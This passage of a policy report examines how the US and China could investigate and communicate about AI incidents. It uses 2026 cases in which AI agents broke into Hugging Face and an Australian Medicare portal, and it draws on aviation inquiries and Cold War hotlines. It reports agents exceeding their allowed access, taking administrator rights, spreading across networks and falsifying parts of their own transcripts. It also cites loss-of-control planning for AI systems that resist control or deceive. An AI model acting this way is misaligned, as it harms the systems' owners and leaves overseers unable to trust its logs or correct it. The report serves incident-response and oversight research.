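Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington imposed new chip restrictions anyway. The meeting still went ahead, and Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport. In 2023 an American secretary of state's visit had been postponed over a stray balloon. This suggests that the two leaders were more determined to keep talking in 2026, although their reasons may have had little to do with AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg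 that the chip restrictions resulted from divisions inside the American administration, and that these divisions gave Beijing a reason to stay close to the president. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year, but did not think it would change the American decision to compete with China.

The restrictions came soon after public attention turned to alleged chip smuggling and to what Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Those concerns look like a likelier influence on the chip policy than any runaway agent.

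Trump still opposed global rules, and he said so again at the Shenzhen summit. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks on AI. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Bessent's interview of 20 November contains the clearest sign that harm from AI could feed the rivalry. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. His argument is close to what people who expect incidents to deepen rivalry predict, because it treats harm connected with a rival's technology as a reason to stay ahead. An official can evidently favour both warning lines and a race, since Bessent also praised the military agreement in that interview. Two months earlier, he had told American companies that they were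 free to slow down.

### Australia's response

The Australian government dealt mainly with OpenAI. Its response to the Medicare intrusion was more probing than anything the United States and China attempted. Besides setting up its taskforce, it published its correspondence about the case, and members of parliament questioned an OpenAI executive.

This pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour quickly, since the company reported the New South Wales case within 48 hours instead of 84 days. It did so before the two countries had negotiated any agreement on AI incidents.

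A rival government would find this harder to copy. OpenAI wanted to repair its standing in Australia, and its executives could appear before a parliament there without much political risk at home. An American executive who answered similar questions in Beijing might be accused of giving secrets to China, and Chinese executives would have the same difficulty in Washington. We can also learn little from the Australian case about how governments warn each other, because OpenAI directly notified the agency whose portal its agent had entered.

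### How much the incidents explain

The table sets out which of these steps were under way before July and whether officials linked them to the incidents.

| Step | Under way before July 2026? | Did officials link it to the incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Yes, agreed in May | Not when they agreed to it |
| Incident channel | No public sign of it | Partly |
| Humans in military decisions | A narrower agreement existed from 2024 | No |
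| Chip restrictions of 16 November | Earlier controls existed | No |
| Australian taskforce and hearing | No | Yes |

Of the steps between the rivals, the incident channel is the most likely to have been influenced by the incidents. Bessent proposed it two months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, and the next day he named uncontrollable agents among the dangers he wanted to discuss. But when he referred to Hugging Face, he was talking about OpenAI's responsibility, and he didn't say the intrusion had led to the proposal. The Chinese account of the summit doesn't mention any particular incident.

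The Medicare intrusion probably had less influence. Albanese announced it on 23 September, three days after Bessent had described the American proposal, so it could not have prompted the proposal unless someone had told Washington privately. It may have made the two governments keener to include the channel in their accounts of the summit two days later.

The US and China also faced other pressures in September. KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reports the proposal alongside warnings from researchers and calls for caution from leading figures in the industry. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) emphasises the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Some of these people may have been reacting to the incidents, which would make the incidents an indirect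 cause of the proposal. The two presidents also needed results from the summit. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the summit as having few breakthroughs, and a promise to set up a warning line was easy for them to make.

The incidents probably helped turn a general promise to talk about AI into a specific promise to exchange warnings. They did not start the diplomacy, and by late November they had not produced a channel publicly known to work. There is little sign that they caused the new trade restrictions, which fit an existing contest over chips.

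Relations between the two governments were also fairly good at the time. They had a trade truce, and their presidents planned to meet four times that year. If incidents tend to speed up whatever is already happening between two countries, one would expect a modest step towards cooperation. The same agreement might have been impossible during a tariff war.

Most importantly, neither government had to decide whether the other had attacked it. OpenAI's agents broke into a private company's systems and an American ally's health portal, and OpenAI accepted responsibility in both cases. The argument that incidents deepen rivalry concerns intrusions into a system that one of the rivals cares about, where the intruder's origin or purpose is disputed. No such case came to light in 2026, so the year's cooperation does little to disprove that argument.

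## Whether rival states can agree on what happened

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that if a Chinese company's model had broken into US-based Hugging Face, it "would be an international crisis". American officials would have needed the Chinese company's records to learn what had happened, and would have had to decide whether to believe them.

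### The records that could settle a dispute

Five kinds of evidence would matter most, and no single government or company is likely to hold them all.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How someone could fake it | Why its holder might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | The company that ran the agent | Edit the files, or let the agent falsify them | They reveal what the agent can do |
| Model identity | The developer | Name a different model | The model may be secret |
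| Operator's instructions | The company, or whoever directed it | Produce harmless instructions and hide the real ones | They reveal how the company tests its models |
| Network traces | The victim, internet companies and intelligence agencies | Route the intrusion through other people's computers | They reveal weak defences or surveillance |
| Timeline | Everyone holds part of it | Alter times or leave out events | It may show that someone ignored a warning |

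Agent logs record the commands an agent ran, the results and often the agent's written reasoning. A victim can sometimes recover part of these logs. Hugging Face found some on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. It inferred from these actions that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues corrected this account of the motive after reading the agents' reasoning.

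It can be just as hard to identify the model from outside. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had more than 17,000 logged events but didn't know which model had produced them, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one. Identifying the model would not necessarily identify the attacker, since anyone can run an open Chinese model.

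The operator's instructions are the best evidence of intention. In the Hugging Face case, the operator told the agents to use only one specified software flaw. But Wijk and colleagues note that agents on the message board also received requests from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. A government could disguise an attack by keeping the official instructions harmless and posting the real ones on a similar board.

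Network traces are harder for one side to invent because several organisations hold copies, but they can point to the wrong party. The agents passed data through a screenshot service, a website-testing service and a customer's computer at the cloud company Modal. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties involved. By then it had also corrected the stated length of the intrusion. A government that had accused someone based on the first version would have found the correction awkward to accept.

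Records are more convincing when they match others collected separately. For example, the stolen credentials and the server name connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, and OpenAI reports that both companies had also found the same account on an outside storage service. Each company had collected its records before it knew what the other had, so neither could easily have tailored them to fit.

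### How far evidence should change a government's mind

An illustrative calculation shows why it matters how hard evidence is to fake. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then finds features of the intrusion that are three times as likely after an attack as after an accident. The odds of an attack rise to 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance.

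The rival now supplies logs that point to an accident. This example assumes an 80 per cent chance that it would supply such logs if the intrusion had been an accident. The table shows how the victim's estimate depends on the chance that a guilty rival could produce equally convincing logs.

| Rival's logs | Chance of such logs after an accident | Chance of such logs after an attack | Victim's new estimate of an attack |
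|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to forge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Hard to forge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Independently checked | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4% |

The last figure comes from multiplying the odds of 3 to 4 by 0.05/0.8, which gives odds of 0.047, or a probability of about 4 per cent. The logs might contain the same words in all three cases, but their value to the victim depends on how hard they are to fake.

In an earlier example, a government that would lose nine times as much by ignoring an attack as by reacting to an accident should react whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. Only the independently checked logs would lower its estimate enough for it to hold back. Even those logs might not be enough for a very suspicious government. If it had started at 60 per cent, the intrusion would have raised its estimate to 82 per cent, and the checked logs would lower it only to 22 per cent.

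More records from the same source may add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the rival sends logs, instructions and a timeline, each four times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Treating them as independent would cut the estimated chance of an attack from 43 to about 1 per cent. But a company that could forge one could probably forge all three to match, and in that case the estimate should fall only to 16 per cent, as it would with a single record. Records held by a cloud company in another country would be stronger evidence than a second file from the accused company.

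The same method applies to a refusal to supply logs. Suppose an innocent rival would let independent investigators check its logs 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could pass the check only 5 per cent of the time. A failure to supply checked logs would then raise the estimated probability of guilt from 43 to 78 per cent. If secrecy rules mean that innocent rivals supply them only 30 per cent of the time, a failure would raise it to just 50 per cent. An agreement that made disclosure routine would therefore help an innocent state to clear itself and make a guilty state's refusal stronger evidence against it.

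### Air-accident inquiries

Governments already investigate air accidents together, even when one of them may be to blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules. It makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and keeps the investigation separate from questions of blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that this country may delegate all or part of the work to another country or a regional body. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative to take part.

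According to the AAIB, Britain's air-accident investigator, these representatives must give the country leading the inquiry all the relevant information they have. They can't reveal the inquiry's progress or findings without that country's consent. In return, they can comment on the draft report and ask for their comments to appear in the published version, so a government that disagrees can put its objections on record without leaving the inquiry.

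The timetable also separates facts from conclusions. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists a preliminary report of factual information as due within 30 days. ICAO expects a public final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

A crash on 25 December 2024 tested these rules between governments in open dispute. An Azerbaijan Airlines plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. According to DefenseMirror's *Brazilian Air Force Completes Decryption of Black Box Recordings*, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, called the downing of the plane criminal and accused Russia of concealing the cause. Kazakhstan led the inquiry, which included representatives from Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil and an ICAO observer, according to The Times of Central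 Asia. Brazil, where the plane's manufacturer is based, extracted the flight recorder data, and Kazakh, Azerbaijani and Russian investigators went there to review it. Russia therefore never had sole control of the recorders, unlike the Soviet Union after it shot down the Korean airliner in 1983.

The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, at first apologised to Aliyev without acknowledging that Russian fire had hit the plane, The Times of Central Asia reported. In October 2025, he said that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. Kazakhstan had not finished its final report by the first anniversary, but its interim findings reported elements of a warhead, according to OC Media. The inquiry probably made a flat denial harder to maintain. But Putin also wanted to repair relations with Azerbaijan, so it is impossible to say how much the evidence contributed to his admission.

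A government can take part in an investigation and still reject its result. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the inquiry to the Netherlands. Russia sent a representative, then rejected important parts of the Dutch findings. In *Publication of Final Reports*, IFALPA and other aviation bodies also complain that some countries publish reports late or never finish them.

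A version of Annex 13 for AI could let the victim's country lead the investigation, with representatives from the countries where the agent's operator and the model's developer are based. But investigators would need an equivalent of the flight recorder. Airliners carry standard recorders built to survive a crash, while AI companies decide for themselves what to log, and an agent may be able to alter the log. Annex 13 covers only civil aircraft, so a similar AI agreement would probably leave out military agents.

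### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows what such an inquiry could examine. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, ending on 16 August. They had seven agreed questions to answer, including what instructions the agents had received, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

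OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

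Inspectors from a rival country could use the same test, because a company that secretly removed a transcript would leave behind messages with no matching transcript. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a company that altered both might not be caught. The test would be much stronger if someone outside the company held a copy of either record.

The inquiry had other weaknesses that a hostile government would notice. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The agents had administrator rights over the message-board system by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board the next day, so the agents could have altered it first. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

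They also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes in the analysis that they missed for some time, and they acknowledged that they might not have detected deliberate deception. Chinese investigators would hardly accept analysis by a model from an American developer they were investigating. Each side could instead analyse the same records with its own model and compare the results, if both had permission to use the records this way.

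The investigators' independence was limited too. They accepted OpenAI's right to redact their report, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Wijk and colleagues' report, wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents.

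The inquiry still identified the agents' instructions, traced the growth of the attack and contradicted the victim's account of the motive. Its findings are much harder to fake than a company's press statement, but easier to fake than independently checked logs. An inquiry into an incident between rival states would also have to establish who outside the company knew about the agents or directed them, which was not one of the seven questions.

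### The Cheonan

Adding foreign experts does not by itself make an inquiry persuasive to a rival. On 26 March 2010, the South Korean warship Cheonan broke in two and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea's inquiry included 24 specialists from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. On 20 May the investigators announced that a torpedo from a North Korean submarine had sunk the ship.

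The damage to the ship suggested an underwater explosion close to the hull but not touching it. Five days before the announcement, a trawler had recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed. The investigators said these matched drawings in North Korean sales material, and one part carried a handwritten Korean mark meaning "No. 1".

North Korea denied responsibility and asked to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence, but South Korea refused. Russia sent naval experts but never officially published their findings. South Korean newspapers reported that the Russian experts doubted the torpedo explanation and thought a mine more likely. China did not endorse the inquiry's conclusion. In July the UN Security Council issued a statement that condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out, and noted North Korea's denial.

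South Korea, the accuser, had controlled the wreck and the torpedo parts, and the foreign experts came from three of its allies and one neutral country, so a sceptic could claim that someone had planted the torpedo. South Korea published its full report only in September, so for almost four months outsiders could not properly examine the reasoning. In a Seoul National University survey that year, only about a third of South Korean respondents said they trusted the findings.

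A better procedure could have answered some of these doubts. North Korean representatives could have watched the tests and added their objections to the report, and a laboratory that China and Russia trusted could have examined the metal. But China and Russia also had political reasons not to condemn North Korea. The calculation describes only what officials should believe, and a government can be convinced by evidence and still refuse to say so in public.

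After an AI incident, it might sometimes be enough for a government to accept the evidence privately. If Chinese officials became convinced that an American intrusion was accidental, they could decide not to retaliate and still criticise Washington publicly. The Cheonan inquiry is therefore a discouraging precedent for agreed public statements, but it shows less about whether evidence can privately persuade a government to hold back.

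The Cheonan inquiry was an example of joint attribution, in which several countries endorse a finding about who was responsible. Chatham House recommends preparing for joint attribution of AI crises, and cites a December 2024 statement in which Britain and the European Union jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. That statement showed allied unity, but it wasn't designed to persuade Moscow. Governments that want a rival to accept their findings have to let it see the evidence before announcing who is to blame, which the United States did not do after the Maine exploded.

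### What companies must report

Domestic reporting rules can preserve evidence before governments start to argue about what happened. The reports also show when a company knew about an incident. The rules vary greatly in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Place | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
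| California | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours |
| China | Organisations whose networks suffer a serious cyber incident | 1 to 4 hours |

The European code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The EU's AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical care or hiring, but they don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

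*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours. OpenAI would have missed that deadline in the Medicare case, since it wrote to the Australian agency at least 29 days after documenting the intrusion. But reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so one would not have made OpenAI discover the June intrusion any sooner.

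California's law concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have required a report about an agent that copied health statistics. It also requires companies to report to Californian officials, not to the foreign victim, so Washington would need an arrangement for getting the information from California before it could pass it to Beijing.

China's rules, in force since November 2025, require the organisation whose network suffered an incident to report it, whether or not AI was involved. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government departments two, and most other organisations four. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, China might get a prompt report from the hospital, and the United States might later get one from the developer. The Chinese rules would not clearly require a Chinese developer to report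 anything if its agent broke into an American hospital.

Governments could combine such reports more easily if the reports all described incidents in the same way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed a format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Using the format is voluntary, and it sets no deadlines. China is not an OECD member, but two governments could adopt the same headings without joining any organisation.

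Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, proposes that American and Chinese researchers begin by tracking incidents and reporting vulnerabilities together. They could compare how models fail and how well their tests work, while each country kept its own laws. He cites Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear materials and reactor safety. He says this kind of cooperation requires only technical competence and coordination, not trust. He seems right about test methods, which each side can try for itself, but too optimistic about incident records, because a government could choose which ones to share to make its own companies look careful.

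Such records could also change the calculation by persuading a government that accidents were more common than it had thought. It might then start with a 10 per cent chance of an attack instead of 20. The intrusion would raise that to 25 per cent, and the hard-to-forge logs would lower it to about 8. This is below the 10 per cent threshold for reacting, so the logs could be enough without the independent checks needed before. But a state planning an attack could study the same records and imitate an accident, so the benefit would not last if governments stopped asking for evidence in individual cases.

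### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Rival states also need some shared understanding of what AI agents can do by accident. A minister who thinks software only follows orders will not believe that 700 agents attacked a company to understand a test. Researchers have therefore tried to establish the general science before a dispute arises.

The main attempt at a shared account is the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 and led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts write it, with advice from representatives of about 30 countries and several international organisations. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, draws on the latest edition. In it, Xiao Qian uses the report's discussion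 of cyberattacks to warn that governments could mistake AI incidents for intentional escalation and may increasingly see system failures as hostile. This is a small but useful sign that a Chinese security scholar and Western scientists can start from the same account of the technology. However, Time reported that the American government declined to support the second edition, published in February 2026.

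The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives, and summarise existing research without recommending particular policies. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. China may therefore give the panel's work more weight than the United States does.

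Neither body investigates incidents. Chatham House suggests that the UN panel or an expanded network of government AI safety institutes could examine what had worked to prevent a crisis. The institutes have more of the technical skills needed to study logs, but China was not a member when governments launched the network in 2024. A more practical choice after a US–China incident might be a laboratory in a third country that both governments had approved beforehand, much as Brazil read the Azerbaijani plane's recorders.

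### Evidence without secrets

Investigators can settle many questions without seeing a model's weights, knowing how the developer trained it, or having working attack code that they could use elsewhere. They mainly need the agent's instructions, the relevant parts of its logs, the times of its actions and the company's response.

A company can make later changes to its logs detectable without immediately showing the logs to anyone. It calculates a hash, a short code produced from the contents of a file, and gives the code to a third party within hours of an incident. Any change to the file would produce a different code, but nobody can reconstruct long logs from the code. If a dispute develops, an inspector can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The company could also hash the model's weights to show later that it had not substituted another model.

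A hash can't show that the file was accurate when it was hashed. Agents falsified parts of some Hugging Face transcripts as they worked, and a hash check would not have caught the changes. Inspectors would still need to compare the file with records from the victim or an internet company.

Two governments could make that comparison without exchanging everything they had. Each could give a list of stolen credentials, server names and accounts linked to the incident to a neutral technician, who would tell them only which entries appeared on both lists. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection from a few such details. The method would need a safeguard to stop a government from filling its list with guesses to learn what its rival had discovered.

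Inspectors could also confirm that an agent had exploited an unknown software flaw without describing the flaw until it was fixed. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws that the agents had exploited in JFrog's software, helped test the fixes, and then described the flaws in its public report.

Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They said that, apart from the redactions they noted, the public version left out nothing important to their conclusions. Governments could similarly publish a short account and let a few approved inspectors read, but not copy, a fuller version. Hugging Face analysed its logs with an open model on its own computers so that no stolen credentials left the company. Inspectors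 could likewise do their analysis without taking sensitive data off site.

Some evidence is still hard to share without revealing a secret. A detailed timeline helps show that agents were moving between tasks with nobody directing them, but it also shows how fast they could take over a network. An inspector could report the order of events without the exact times, which would hide much of the agents' speed. A suspicious government would then have to trust the inspector's judgement that the omitted times were not evidence of an attack.

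## Whether joint plans and warning lines would work

Investigators need days or weeks to establish whether an intrusion was an accident, but a government whose hospitals have lost their computers has only hours to decide whether to cut network links, put its cyber forces on alert or accuse a rival. A joint contingency plan would set out what officials in both countries should do in those hours. The United States and China have no publicly known plan for AI incidents, so the case for one rests on proposals, the record of earlier warning arrangements and a few exercises.

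### The parts of a plan

The table divides a plan into eight parts. The examples are invented.

| Part | What the two governments settle in advance | Example for an escaped AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which events the plan covers | An agent from one country enters hospital networks in the other |
| Trigger | When somebody must act | Two or more hospitals can't treat patients normally |
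| First notification | What the first message contains | Times, affected systems, assumed cause, whether the agent has stopped |
| Contacts | Who answers at any hour | A technical duty officer and a senior official who can reach leaders |
| Company duties | What AI developers and cloud companies must do | Stop the agent, keep the records, tell their own government |
| Measures at home | What each state does on its own territory | Disconnect affected servers and search for other copies |
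| Public statements | What each side says in the first days | Confirm the outage but name no culprit for 48 hours |
| Exercises | How often officials practise | A monthly test call and a yearly drill |

Planners have to decide how bad an event to prepare for. Jackson argues that the ability to absorb frequent, limited accidents could determine which country gains most from AI. In his view, a long competition begins once somebody has developed advanced AI, and a country that didn't develop it first could still come out ahead if accidents did it less harm. If he is right, each government has a selfish reason to prepare for ordinary incidents, whatever its rival does.

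Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for catastrophes in which people can regain control only by accepting extreme losses. He distinguishes accidents, such as a swarm of agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For systems that resist control and adapt, he recommends increasingly drastic measures, which officials would authorise one at a time. The mildest isolate particular systems, stronger ones divide or shut down networks, and the most extreme would cut off power despite catastrophic damage to society.

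Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside, though he notes that stopping a system that has spread abroad would require states to either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. A rival could misread even domestic measures. If American officials suddenly began disconnecting data centres, their Chinese counterparts might suspect that the United States was protecting itself before an attack. In the first hours, it might also be unclear whether a system was malfunctioning or resisting. A joint plan should therefore begin with steps that make sense in both cases, and each side should tell the other when it takes them.

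Agreeing on what should trigger an emergency response is harder than listing scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response. Experts also disagree about which warning signs matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including scheming, manipulation and deception by an AI system, so that organisations can agree on their responses before the danger becomes acute. But these signs mostly appear in companies' own tests, where foreign governments can't see them, so they would suit regular talks between experts better than urgent warnings.

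Harm is a more practical trigger because the victim can observe it. It would also exclude cases that might overload the line. In October 2026, researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent acknowledged some unintended web browsing but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models. This activity might have required a warning under a rule about unauthorised access, but clearly not under one about harm to patients.

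The contents of a first notification are the easiest part to settle, because the 1986 nuclear convention already provides a model, which lets a state report an assumed cause. An AI version should also have the sender say which defensive measures it is taking, so that the recipient doesn't mistake them for preparations to attack. It should let the victim send the first message, since the victim may notice the damage long before the company responsible notices that its AI has escaped.

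### Contacts, companies and powers at home

Somebody with technical knowledge and access to leaders has to answer the message. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving formal crisis duties to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes already have agreements with developers that give them access other agencies lack, but they would need more money and staff who work close to political leaders. Wilkinson and colleagues also want the institutes to host teams of experts who could help other countries in an emergency, starting with allies. China would probably be left out, so Washington and Beijing would still need their own pair of contacts.

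Cloud companies, as well as AI developers, would also have to be reachable at night. A cloud company may be able to identify the customer whose servers are attacking a hospital before the customer knows anything is wrong. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who disclose risks. That protection could matter if managers hesitate to report an incident. Kyle Chan told AFP that Chinese AI companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", and American companies also have reputations to protect.

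The two governments also need legal power to act at home. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems, and courts could check for abuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends that China build on its "One Plan, Three Systems" framework for emergencies, which dates from the early 2000s. The two countries' laws do not need to match, as long as each government can stop an agent on its territory when the other asks.

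A promise about public statements would probably be the first part of a joint plan to break. Leaders can agree to name no culprit for 48 hours, but they can't stop newspapers, opposition politicians or grieving families from naming one. A narrower promise, that officials will describe the cause as unknown while it is unknown, could still be useful, and would have been an improvement after the Maine exploded.

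### Writing the plan before an incident

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments keep draft agreements ready. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were willing to accept it. They say a ready-made AI agreement would work only if states settled its scope and main obligations beforehand, left some details adjustable, and used existing bodies to put it into effect.

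The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft can wait for the right political moment, but weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster produced it. Governments also added it to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had worked for decades, and AI has no comparable treaty. That lack would be a smaller problem for a short notification plan than for a broad agreement, because two governments can operate a telephone line without an international organisation.

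Scientists from China and Western countries, who met in Venice in September 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), have called for a more ambitious plan. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes "emergency preparedness agreements", under which national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. The authorities would also set "tripwires", or warning thresholds. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that the scientists wanted an international body to bring these authorities together and eventually help audit safety rules across countries. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that they wanted to start at once because they thought highly capable systems would probably arrive within decades but could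 arrive very soon.

The statement is evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on what preparation should include, but it did not commit their governments to anything. Its proposals vary greatly in how much they would require states to reveal. Registering models could expose what a country was building, while reporting that an agent had disabled a hospital would expose much less. Governments could therefore adopt the incident reports and contingency plans first without accepting the rest.

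Others put more weight on regular contact. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April, where they discussed loss of control with Chinese researchers and officials. They concluded that there was a basis for structured talks, but they had travelled to promote such talks and so were likely to look for one. After the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

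In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It would have separate groups for military and civilian matters, and technical officials and company representatives would take part. They borrow the format from the 1998 US–China agreement on military safety at sea and argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The naval talks did last, but the 2001 collision showed that regular meetings can teach officials whom to call without ensuring that the person they call is authorized to answer.

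### The Moscow–Washington line

The best-known warning line opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to give urgent messages to a telegraph company's runner. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024, Lawfare) quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling that he hoped the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The new line connected teleprinters, not telephones. Written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think, and left both sides with a record.

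American and Soviet leaders first relied on the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. An AI incident would require something close to this, with one side explaining an action that the other could see and might misunderstand.

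Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue. The line worked that time too, but faster communication could not help because neither side had misunderstood the other.

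Operators kept the line ready by sending test messages every hour, often passages from literature. Operators of the AI incident channel could easily do the same. If nobody answers a test message, engineers can fix the fault before the channel is needed.

### The 1971 agreement and the false alarms

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on when they had to use their hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless. They also had to notify each other of events that could create such a risk when their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference.

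This agreement is one of the closest precedents for an AI plan because it deals with accidents that could look like attacks. But each government judged for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack after data from an exercise entered the live system. Brezhnev complained to Carter once the false alarm had become public. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported approaching American missiles, and the outside world did not learn of it until the 1990s. A government could argue that it had nothing to report once its officers had recognised an alarm as false and the danger was over, but its rival then lost the chance to learn how fragile the warning system was.

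The Soviet government behaved differently in October 1986, after an explosion and fire on one of its submarines carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic. It informed the United States within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It may have learned from the criticism of its silence after Chernobyl, less than six months earlier. It may also have expected the US Navy to find the damaged submarine anyway. AI companies and governments will more often be able to fix a problem and tell nobody, as the warning officers could.

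### The risk reduction centres

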